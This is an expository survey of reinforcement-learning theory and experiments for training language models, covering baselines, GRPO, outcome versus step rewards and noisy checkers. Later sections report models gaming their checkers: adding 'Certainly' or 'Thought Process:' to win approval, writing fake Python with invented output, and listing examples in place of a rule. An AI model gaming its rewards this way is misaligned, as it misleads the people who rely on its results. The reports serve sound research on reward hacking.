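Suppose a learner chooses between action A, which earns a reward of 1 on average, and action B, which earns 0. Its policy has a single parameter θ, and it picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ = 0 and rises with θ. The average reward is then p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). This slope is 1/4 when θ = 0, so training should push θ up.

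Policy-gradient methods estimate this slope from samples. In the classic version, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the learner tries an action a, receives a reward R, and changes θ in proportion to

R × d log π(a)/dθ,

where π(a) is the probability of the action it took. The second factor is 1 − p for A and −p for B, which at even odds is 1/2 and −1/2. A positive reward therefore makes the preceding action more likely, and a larger reward does so more strongly. Half the time the learner picks A and the update is 1/2. The other half it picks B and the update is 0. The average is 1/4, exactly the slope.

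If both rewards also include random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 4, a single try of A might earn 3, and a single try of B might earn 2. The average update is still 1/4, because the noise averages zero after either action.

But individual updates are now much less reliable. The luck enters each update multiplied by 1/2 or −1/2, so it adds 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the variance, which rises from 1/16 to 17/16. The standard error of an average, its typical distance from the true value, is √(variance / number of samples). To estimate 1/4 with a standard error of 10 percent, or 0.025, the learner needs 100 samples without the luck and 1,700 with it.

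### Subtracting a baseline

Even without noise, the learner needed 100 samples, because the update was sometimes 1/2 and sometimes 0. Subtracting a baseline of 1/2 from every reward removes this variation. The reward is then 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B, so the update is 1/4 whichever action the learner picks, and one sample is enough. With noise of variance 4, the same baseline only reduces the number of samples needed from 1,700 to 1,600.

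A baseline doesn't change the average update, because the factor d log π(a)/dθ averages p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. For this to hold, the baseline must not depend on the action just sampled (*ARCA*, 2026). Subtracting 1 after A and 0 after B, for example, would remove the difference in reward that the learner is supposed to discover.

However, a baseline can depend on luck. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of reward variance come from a shock that the designer can measure and that affects both actions equally, such as the difficulty of the question. Subtracting the shock as well leaves a variance of 1, and the learner needs only 400 samples.

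| Rewards | Baseline | Variance of one update | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0, no noise | None | 1/16 | 100 |
| 1 and 0, noise of variance 4 | None | 17/16 | 1,700 |
| 1 and 0, noise of variance 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 1 and 0, noise of variance 4 | 1/2 plus the common shock | 1/4 | 400 |
| 11 and 10, no noise | None | 441/16 | 44,100 |

The last row qualifies the earlier point that the level of the rewards hardly matters. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves A 1 better than B, but the updates now swing between 5.5 and −5, and the learner needs 44,100 samples to estimate their small average. A baseline of 10.5 would reduce this to one sample.

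Subtracting the common shock is the same operation as relative performance pay, which helped the typist's client only if the typist was risk-averse. The learner is risk-neutral, yet the subtraction saves its designer 1,200 samples. At a cent per sample, information about the shock is worth up to $12 for this one update.

Information about luck is therefore still valuable to a risk-neutral learner, but its value now depends on how much samples cost. That value is small if a program generates and checks answers for almost nothing, and large if an expert has to grade each one.

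An employer can also respond to noise by lowering the piece rate, but weakening the reward doesn't help a designer facing this kind of noise. Multiplying every reward by 1/5 shrinks the average update and its standard error by the same factor, so the learner needs as many samples as before.

### Comparing answers with one another

The designer of a language model can get a baseline by having the model answer the same question several times. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each answer against the others in its group. If the K answers to a question earn rewards r₁, …, r_K, the score for answer i is

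Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The update then uses Aᵢ in place of the reward. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about 1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. On an easier question with six correct answers, Aᵢ would be about 0.58 for each correct answer.

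Subtracting the group mean removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but it slightly breaks the rule about baselines because the mean includes each answer's own reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average update by 1/K, or one eighth here, without changing its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation serves a different purpose from subtracting the baseline. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the division as a way to set the step size for each question. When a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a question, the slope of its average reward changes slowly as training adjusts the model, so a larger step is safe. The standard deviation is small on such questions, so dividing by it enlarges the step.

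Their theorem guarantees faster progress when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. For a reward of 1 or 0, a question's standard deviation is below 0.4 if the model's success rate is under 20 percent or over 80 percent. The proof assumes that the learner knows each slope exactly and that questions don't interfere with one another, so it doesn't address noise. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but made no clear difference to one with 7 billion. When rewards are noisy, the division can also bias what the learner comes to prefer.

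### Variance that the learner needs

In the linear model of pay, all the variance in output comes from luck. A learner's rewards also vary because it tries different actions, and it can learn only from this second kind of variation. In the two-action example, the reward has a variance of 4.25, of which 4 comes from luck and 0.25 from the learner's choice between A and B. If the learner always chose B, it would never find out that A is better.

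This makes noise more expensive as the learner settles down. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the noise alone requires

100σ²/(p(1 − p))

samples to estimate the slope within 10 percent. With σ² = 4, that is 1,600 at even odds, about 4,400 when the learner picks A 90 percent of the time and about 40,000 when it picks A 99 percent of the time. By then there is little left to gain if A is the better action. A learner that had drifted towards B by bad luck would face the same numbers, and would need them to recover.

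The reward for a mathematics question with a checkable answer may not depend on luck. In the setting that Ge and colleagues study, the same answer always earns the same score, so the reward variance comes entirely from variation in the model's answers. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

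In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models on multi-turn tasks and sorted the training questions into six groups by the variance of the model's rewards. The part of the update that came from the task grew steadily with this variance. The part that came from the penalty for drifting and a bonus for varied text was about the same in every group, so it dominated where rewards barely varied.

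They argue that this imbalance causes a failure they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the question. They propose updating the model only on the questions with the most reward variance, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

Their analysis separates useful differences between answers from luck in sampling and in the environment, but the filter ranks questions by total variance. This shortcut is reasonable when a checker gives the same answer the same score every time. In the two-action example, a question on which A and B were equally good would have a variance of 4, all of it from luck, and the filter would rank it far above a noiseless question with a variance of 1/4. A designer who uses reward variance as a guide therefore has to know how much of it comes from luck.

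### One reward for many steps

A language model may write thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before anyone scores the answer. In the update that *ARCA* gives for this case, the final reward multiplies the term for every token:

R × (sum over all tokens of d log π(token)/dθ).

If the final answer is right, the update makes every step more likely, including a mistake the model later corrected. If the answer is wrong, the update makes the sound steps less likely too. Working out which steps deserve the reward is the credit assignment problem.

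Suppose a learner makes ten choices like the one between A and B, with no noise in the rewards, and each A adds 1 to the total. If the designer scores each choice separately and subtracts 1/2, one attempt gives the correct update for all ten choices. If the designer sees only the total and subtracts its average of 5, the other nine choices act as noise in the update for any one choice. The learner then needs 900 attempts to estimate the update for one choice with a standard error of 10 percent, or 9,900 if there are a hundred choices. This noise comes entirely from the learner's own varied actions at other steps.

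The learner needs many more attempts if the reward is 1 when every choice is right and 0 otherwise. Without a baseline, it needs 100 × (1/P − 1) attempts, where P is its chance of getting every choice right. With ten choices and even odds on each, P is 1/1,024 and the learner needs 102,300 attempts. If it already makes each choice correctly 90 percent of the time, P is about 0.35 and it needs only 187.

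*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which a model had to produce a sequence exactly right and received a reward only at the end. The sequences were seven to ten symbols long, with two possible symbols at each position, and the model made eight attempts at each task. After training with GRPO and no penalty for drifting, the model got 66.6 percent of the shortest sequences wrong, and it learned almost nothing on sequences longer than eight symbols.

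*Target Policy Optimization* attributes the learner's difficulty mainly to too little useful signal, not to noisy updates. A rough calculation supports this. A model that guessed at random would have at least one success in a group of eight about once in 16 groups with seven symbols, but only about once in 128 groups with ten. In the other groups, every attempt earns zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

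### When the final result is enough

Outcome supervision rewards a learner only for the final result, while process supervision rewards it for each step. These correspond to output pay and input pay. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), step rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards, and easier for the learner to exploit if the designer specifies them badly.

The calculations for ten choices suggest that outcome supervision needs many more samples, but they assume one training method. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask how much information a designer can extract from the results at most. They start from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with its total reward. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, then trains the learner on these estimates as if somebody had scored each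 step.

Errors at different steps could cancel. The method might credit the first step with 1 too much and the second with 1 too little, and the totals would still match. This is harmless if the errors are the same whatever the learner does, because they cancel for every policy. It would be harmful if only action A at the first step received the extra credit. But if the records contain both A and B at the first step, followed by the same range of later steps, the error would show up as predicted totals that are too high for attempts that began with A.

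The records must therefore contain the actions that a better policy would take. Jia and colleagues express this coverage condition through the coefficient

C = the largest value of d_new(s, a)/d_old(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the probability that a policy reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there. The numerator refers to the policy under evaluation and the denominator to the policy that produced the records. If C is 2, the new policy does nothing more than twice as often as the old one did.

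Suppose the old policy chose between A and B with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the new policy always picks A. If the state records only which step the learner has reached, C is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2. Comparing whole attempts instead gives 1,024, because the old policy had a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking A ten times in a row, and this number doubles with every extra step. Jia and colleagues proved that outcome supervision need only depend on C, where researchers had expected it to depend on the larger number.

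With n recorded attempts of H steps, their estimate of a policy's average reward is off by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ)/n),

where N is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For a given accuracy, the required number of attempts grows in proportion to C and no faster than the cube of H. Process supervision also needs a number of attempts proportional to C, so the difference between them is at most a polynomial in H. That can still be large, since the bound allows eight times as many attempts when the number of steps doubles.

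The condition is hard to meet for a language model because, as Jia and colleagues point out, the model's state usually includes everything it has written so far. Each final state then has only one possible history, which raises C in the example from 2 to 1,024. If the old policy had picked A 90 percent of the time at each step, C would be only about 2.9 even with the full history in the state. The theorem is therefore most useful for models that already succeed fairly often, and for those models the simple policy gradient also needed only 187 attempts.

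### Making step rewards out of results

A designer who can restart a task from the middle can also use final results to set a reward for each step. The learner completes the same partial answer many times, and the designer estimates how much the latest step changed the chance of success. Jia and colleagues call this change, measured against the policy's average from that point, the step's advantage. They proved that rewarding advantages leads to the same best policy as rewarding the final result.

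Rewarding the chance of success without subtracting the average can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a learner first chooses X or Y. After X, one of the two possible second steps always succeeds and the other always fails. After Y, each succeeds 80 percent of the time. The best plan is to choose X and then the step that always succeeds.

If the current policy chooses at random, its chance of success is 0.5 after X and 0.8 after Y. Adding up the chance of success after each step gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the best plan, which starts with X, and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for Y, so the learner would choose Y. The policy's average chance of success at the start is 0.65, so adding up the advantages instead gives −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 for the best plan and 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 for Y. The best plan now ranks first because each total equals the plan's chance of success minus 0.65.

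These rewards resemble input pay, but nobody has to know what good work looks like. The designer needs only a reliable check of the final result and enough computing power to complete each partial answer many times. This may be cheaper than paying people to judge each step, but the estimates are also noisy, and repeated attempts reduce that noise.

### Learners that gather their own data

A reinforcement learner usually creates its own records as it goes, and it may never try the actions it needs to learn about. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. It replaces the coverage coefficient with one that is small if some single set of records could cover everything the candidate policies might do. When it is small, the paper's method with outcome rewards needs only about H times as many attempts as a leading method with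 process rewards.

They also found a two-step task in which the reward depends on d features of the learner's actions. If the learner sees a reward after each step, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with d². If it sees only the total, the number grows exponentially in d, because the task becomes as hard as a known search problem in which all actions look equally good except those near a hidden target. Chen and colleagues conclude that good structure in the step rewards may not help a learner that sees only their sum. The two theorems are consistent because no manageable set of records could cover all the candidate policies here.

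### Why early steps can be hard to judge

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long tasks. He assumes that each later step partly erases the difference between a good earlier step and a bad one. A later step may correct an early mistake or undo a good start.

Suppose each later step has a 5 percent chance of switching the work from on track to off track, or back again. If the first step decides whether the work starts on track, it changes the chance of success by 100 percentage points when no steps remain, by about 12 points when 20 remain and by about half a point when 50 remain. Emadi measures the remaining information by a factor η, which is 0.81 per step in this example. To tell a good step from a bad one with k steps remaining, somebody who sees only final results needs at least

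(1 − ε)²/(η^k Δ²)

results, where Δ² measures how different the work is immediately after the good step and the bad one, and ε is the tolerated error. At η = 0.81, every ten extra steps multiply this number by about eight.

The bound also applies to factories. In Emadi's example, a semiconductor plant has 50 stages and test results for 10,000 finished wafers, and Δ² is 0.2. If η is 0.85, the results can reveal problems up to about 47 stages before the end, so the plant needs at least one intermediate check. If η is 0.90, they can reveal problems up to 72 stages back, so the final test may be enough. An intermediate check helps because information about a problem then has to survive only until the next check.

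Extra attempts from the same starting point, as in GRPO, add limited information when their results are correlated. If the results of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.1, the designer learns no more from even a huge number of attempts than from ten independent ones.

Emadi explains that his result doesn't contradict that of Jia and colleagues, because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps in his setting. Process supervision also provides different information in the two papers. In Jia and colleagues' theorem, step rewards show only how the total reward is divided among the steps. Emadi's step labels show whether each step was valid, which an expert or a proof checker might know even when the step's validity barely affects the final result.

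The bound also doesn't measure how much the learner loses by getting a step wrong. If the first step changes the chance of success by only half a percentage point, it is hard to judge from results, but getting it wrong also lowers the chance of success by only that much under the learner's current policy. A designer who cares only about the average reward may be able to ignore such a step. Early steps matter more once the learner makes and undoes fewer mistakes in later steps, but their effect on the result is then also easier to see. Emadi's argument for step labels is stronger when the steps matter in themselves, as in a proof that a reader has to be able to follow.

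Step labels also need to be combined with the right formula. Emadi gives the example of a hundred-step process in which each step is right 99 percent of the time. If each valid step earns one point, the process averages 99 points out of 100, but all hundred steps are right only 37 percent of the time. A designer who adds up the step rewards could therefore be satisfied with a learner whose proofs usually contain an error.

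Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers a related task, training a program to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo claims that for a chain of n steps, training with outcome labels requires about n/log n times as many examples as training with step labels. But the theorem's two error bounds are nearly the same size when there are many examples, so they don't imply such a gap. Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on a set of mathematics problems. Even if that figure is right, a single ratio can't show how the gap changes with the length of the chain.

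### Learning from worked examples

Other theorems concern learners that study an expert's examples instead of receiving rewards for their own attempts. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, suppose that the expert applies one fixed rule T times, adding a symbol each time, and that the last symbol is the answer. One learner sees the whole chain of symbols and another sees only the answer, and both have to predict the answers to new questions.

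For any class of rules that is learnable from single steps, the number of examples needed by the learner that sees the whole chain doesn't depend on the chain's length, T. For the learner that doesn't see the whole chain, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the class. Seeing the steps helps because the expert uses the same rule at every step, so each chain contains many examples of it. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that longer chains don't require more examples even when the learner has to reproduce the entire chain.

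A language model doesn't follow a fixed rule in this sense, because it chooses each token at random from a set of probabilities. A full chain shows only one random draw at each step. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) found that a learner that sees only the answer can need about M/ε times as many examples as one that sees full chains, where M is the number of steps and ε the tolerated error. The factor can't be much larger than that if the learner with full chains has to meet a somewhat stricter standard of accuracy.

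They also worked out a more natural example, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a weighted sum of the last d symbols. After d² steps, a learner that sees full chains needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while one that sees only answers needs a number roughly proportional to d². With a memory of 100 symbols, the second learner needs about a hundred times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

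Doron-Arad and colleagues found a further gap, this one in computing time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class of rules from answers alone, however many examples it uses, but an efficient algorithm can learn it from full chains. Jia and colleagues count samples, not computing time, so a designer could have enough results to identify the best policy but no practical way to find it.

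## Training experiments with noisy and step-by-step rewards

In theory, noise that averages to zero only increases the number of samples a learner needs. A language model trained with an unreliable checker should therefore eventually become as good as one trained with a perfect checker. Several research groups have tested this by deliberately adding errors to a checker, and their results depend on the kind of error. Other experiments compare rewarding individual steps with rewarding only the final result.

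### A checker that is better than chance

Suppose a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Its hit rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure the program's reliability by

J = hit rate − false-alarm rate.

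A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. A checker that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.7. If its errors are random, a right answer earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how a model changes when it trains on one question with GRPO. Let w be the probability that the model's answer is wrong. Then

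dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η sets the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. GRPO divides by σ, so J/σ is the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. One factor of w(1 − w) is the slope from the two-action example, and the other converts a change in the model's parameter into a change in probability.

Since η, σ and the powers of w are positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, w falls towards 0 and the model improves. When J is zero, the model drifts without learning, and when J is negative, it gets steadily worse. The size of J affects only the speed. If the model is right half the time and the checker misjudges a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and learning is half as fast as with a perfect checker.

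Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs for about 10,000 problems. They judged each program with automatic tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They did five runs per setting, and each run went through the problems twice, in 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems at the first attempt.

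| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the experiment, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The claim that noise leaves the end point unchanged rests on the equation alone, because the models with noisy checkers were still behind when training stopped.

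The speeds fit the equation less well. At the starting success rate, the equation implies that the model with J = −0.1 should change about fifteen times more slowly than the one with J = 1, yet the model with J = −0.1 lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model writes longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero. More right answers would then be rejected, which would lower J further.

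Rejecting correct programs did less harm than accepting wrong ones, even though J was 0.3 in both cases. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas favour the checker that accepts wrong programs. The equation explains the result better when applied to early training. While the model fails most problems, a checker that accepts very little produces a small σ, and dividing by it makes the updates larger. At a success rate of 13 percent, the equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with the checker that rejects correct programs.

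### When noise changes the end point

Rad and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Their theory predicts that noise does change the end point when the penalty is on, and the earlier formula for the best policy under such a penalty gives the same result. A perfect checker multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), and one with random errors multiplies them by exp(J/β). If a model starts out right 20 percent of the time and β is 0.5, a perfect checker raises its accuracy to 65 percent, while a checker with J = 0.5 raises it to only 40 percent, however long training lasts.

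When a penalty constrains the model, random errors therefore have the same effect as a lower piece rate. A designer who knows J can undo this effect by lowering β in proportion.

Experiments with the penalty on can show large losses in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and left out a standard limit on the size of updates, which may account for part of the loss. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proposes adjusting the rewards for estimated error rates. On one set of programming problems, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.01 to 10.50 percent, but another's only from 8.55 to 8.68 percent.

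### Errors that change every time

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, without a drift penalty on 374 short programming problems. The model wrote sixteen programs for each problem, and each program had to pass three tests. With a set probability, the researchers inverted every test result for all sixteen programs. They made a new random draw each time training returned to the problem.

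The score below is roughly the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, measured with correct tests near the end of training. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Chance of inverting the results | Score | Difference from clean training | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 points | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 points | −2.9 to +1.8 |
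| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 points | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 points | −13.1 to −3.8 |

With up to 20 percent noise, the average score stayed within 1 point of the score from clean training. But the intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of almost 3 points, and they don't include the uncertainty from using only 90 test problems. In the revised version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say that the results don't establish a general tolerance for noise.

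Inverting a whole group's results flips the sign of the score GRPO gives each program. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, and J is also 0.6. The average noisy update points the same way as the clean one until the chance of inversion reaches one half.

At J = 0.6, Plesner and colleagues' model kept nearly all the gain from clean training, while Rad and colleagues' model lost more than a quarter of it at J = 0.7. The length of training may explain much of the difference. According to the settings Plesner and colleagues list, their model trained on each problem about 33 times, so correct verdicts on other passes could outweigh a wrong one. Rad and colleagues' model trained on each problem twice. The experiments also used different models and problems, so this comparison is only suggestive.

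Plesner and colleagues also compared four patterns of error, each at a rate of 10 percent. The scores here are averages of each run's best score. Clean training reached 0.900.

| What the researchers inverted together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Each test result separately | 0.854 |
| All test results for one program | 0.864 |
| One test's results for all sixteen programs | 0.893 |
| All results for all sixteen programs | 0.891 |

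Errors shared by the whole group of answers did less harm than errors affecting only some of them, which can change the ranking within the group. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern, but most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

The model looks more robust to noise than it was, because the noise never affected the 0.25 penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. Even with random test results, the model could learn to finish its answers and mark the code. At 50 percent noise, its best score still averaged 0.599, though scores later fell to about 0.35 and varied very widely between runs.

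Other models tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped. J is 0.4 at that noise level, so the equation predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

### Wrong labels that stay wrong

According to Gupta and Joshi, Rulin Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards improved the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Training with wrong answers as labels also seemed to work almost as well as training with right ones.

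Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replied that many of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software did not recognise the listed answer when it was written in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4 percent of the labels using a stronger model and checks by hand.

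They then trained the same model on the labels that were still wrong. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent.

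This reply doesn't explain the gain from random rewards, which Zhu and Kang did not test. They tried random numbers as labels, and the model became worse than before training. Random rewards may have brought out abilities the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6 percent of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse.

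Zhu and Kang found similar losses with errors people had made. The task was to turn a question in English into a database query. They found mistakes in 372 of the 600 examples they checked from a widely used training set. Five models trained on the original examples scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to correct for noise did not reliably help, perhaps because it assumes that errors are independent of the question.

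### Reward variance and reward bias

Plesner and colleagues decided afresh on every visit to a question whether to invert the result, whereas Zhu and Kang's labels stayed the same throughout training. If training visits a question 33 times and each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of an inverted reward, wrong updates will outnumber right ones in fewer than one in ten thousand such questions. These independent errors add variance to the reward, and more visits reduce its effect.

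If 20 percent of questions instead have a fixed wrong label, training on each of those questions pushes the model the wrong way on all 33 visits. This is reward bias, and further training reinforces it. A right answer never matches the wrong label, so the hit rate for each of these questions is zero, and J is negative if the model sometimes gives the listed wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang's mathematical labels made this likely, because they were wrong answers the model had given earlier. During training, the model earned an average reward 149 percent higher with these labels than with correct ones. It also wrote shorter answers and varied them less, which left it fewer chances to find the right one.

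Fixed errors can still partly cancel across questions, because a model applies what it learns from one question to others. This may be why 10 percent wrong labels lowered the score by only 1.5 points. None of these experiments varied only whether the errors persisted, with the same model, problems and error rate, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Persistent errors don't always do lasting harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. A checker graded the answers, and its mistakes depended on how an answer was written. Each problem appeared only once, so a model could not memorise a wrong label, but it could learn which kinds of answers the checker misjudged.

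In one test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the right ones, so the models received almost no reward. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models had found a way to get rewarded for right answers, so the error only delayed their learning.

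Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", OLMo3-7B began its answers with that word and its arithmetic accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. The model had learned to write something that looked like a computer program and make up its output.

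Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the true scores of answers with and without the word. Answers with "Certainly" were otherwise mostly sound, so rewarding the word did not discourage good arithmetic. Answers with "python" were worse than average, so rewarding them taught the model to stop doing what worked. The harm also depends on how often the model uses the word before training, because it can't learn to exploit a reward error it never encounters.

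The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, and training stalled. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept near misses on only one side, they halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the result was worse because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

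Using a perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to make up most of the loss in cases where training had stalled. Egashira and colleagues had to use it every second step to prevent collapse.

Checkers in ordinary use make exploitable mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a language model as its judge. Eventually, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge tended to approve. But they also cite faulty programming tests that the model hadn't learned to exploit. Those tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and left performance on other problems almost unchanged.

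Plesner and colleagues' trial of model-based checkers also suggests exploitation. They asked another language model to predict whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, so the smaller judge may have led to the worse outcome by accepting too many incorrect ones. They ran each judge only once and did not isolate the cause.

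For the risk-neutral mechanic, a noisy measure of the right thing was better than an exact but distorted one. The experiments suggest the same is true for language models, as long as the noise leaves J above zero and the model can find and exploit the distortion in the exact measure.

### Rewarding steps or results

Step rewards could reduce the number of samples a model needs, but the checker can then be wrong at every step. Lightman and colleagues released an early set of step labels, PRM800K, with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they showed that step-level supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. They used their checkers to choose the best of several finished answers, which gives a model no opportunity to learn the checker's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the human labels in PRM800K are wrong.

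DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025 by rewarding results on mathematics and programming tasks. Plesner and colleagues credit it with showing that such rewards can produce a strong reasoning model, with less risk of gaming than a learned reward model. A version called R1-Zero gave steadily longer answers during training and began to reconsider its steps and try alternatives, although DeepSeek did not directly reward any of this. But longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of progress, since Plesner and colleagues' models improved while their answers became shorter.

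Direct comparisons have since found cases where step rewards work better. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy rose from 33.1 percent to 53.8 percent when only final answers were rewarded (outcome supervision), and to 63.7 percent when steps were rewarded (process supervision). Weighting the two rewards equally gave 57.4 percent. Putting a tenth of the weight on steps gave 49.3 percent, lower than outcome supervision alone.

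*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained models to analyse data. The model trained with outcome rewards stopped improving after about 200 steps. By then its answers varied little, so it had few differences to learn from. The answers of the model trained with process rewards stayed more varied, and that model kept improving and ended with higher accuracy on two test sets.

Models can also game step rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools. When the step rewards had a fixed weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished video fell. The model kept using tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Fading out the step rewards between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed the problem. The average score across three types of task was then 0.568, only slightly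 above the 0.559 for outcome rewards alone.

*VeriGate* (2026) attributes the danger of rewarding steps to the checkers, which are usually learned models. Gupta and Joshi report that in the paper's experiments, using such a checker as the reward reduced a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1 to 31.2 percent. The paper's method avoids this by using the step checker only when every attempt at a problem has failed, since the final answers then provide no guidance. Otherwise it relies on the answer key.

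*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) instead learns step rewards from successful and unsuccessful attempts. It proves that the policy that maximises these step rewards also maximises the reward for results. In principle, the step rewards speed up learning without changing what the model should do.

Outcome supervision can also reward a model for reaching a right answer by invalid reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes adding a reward for valid steps to discourage this. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a model should find a general rule that sorts examples into groups. The checker tested only the groups, and on up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles, one model listed the examples instead of finding a rule.

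### Learning to check steps from results alone

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model a problem and somebody else's solution. The model reasoned about the solution, marked each step as valid or invalid, and then decided whether the final answer was right. It received a reward of 1 if this decision was correct and 0 otherwise, so it got no direct reward for marking the steps correctly.

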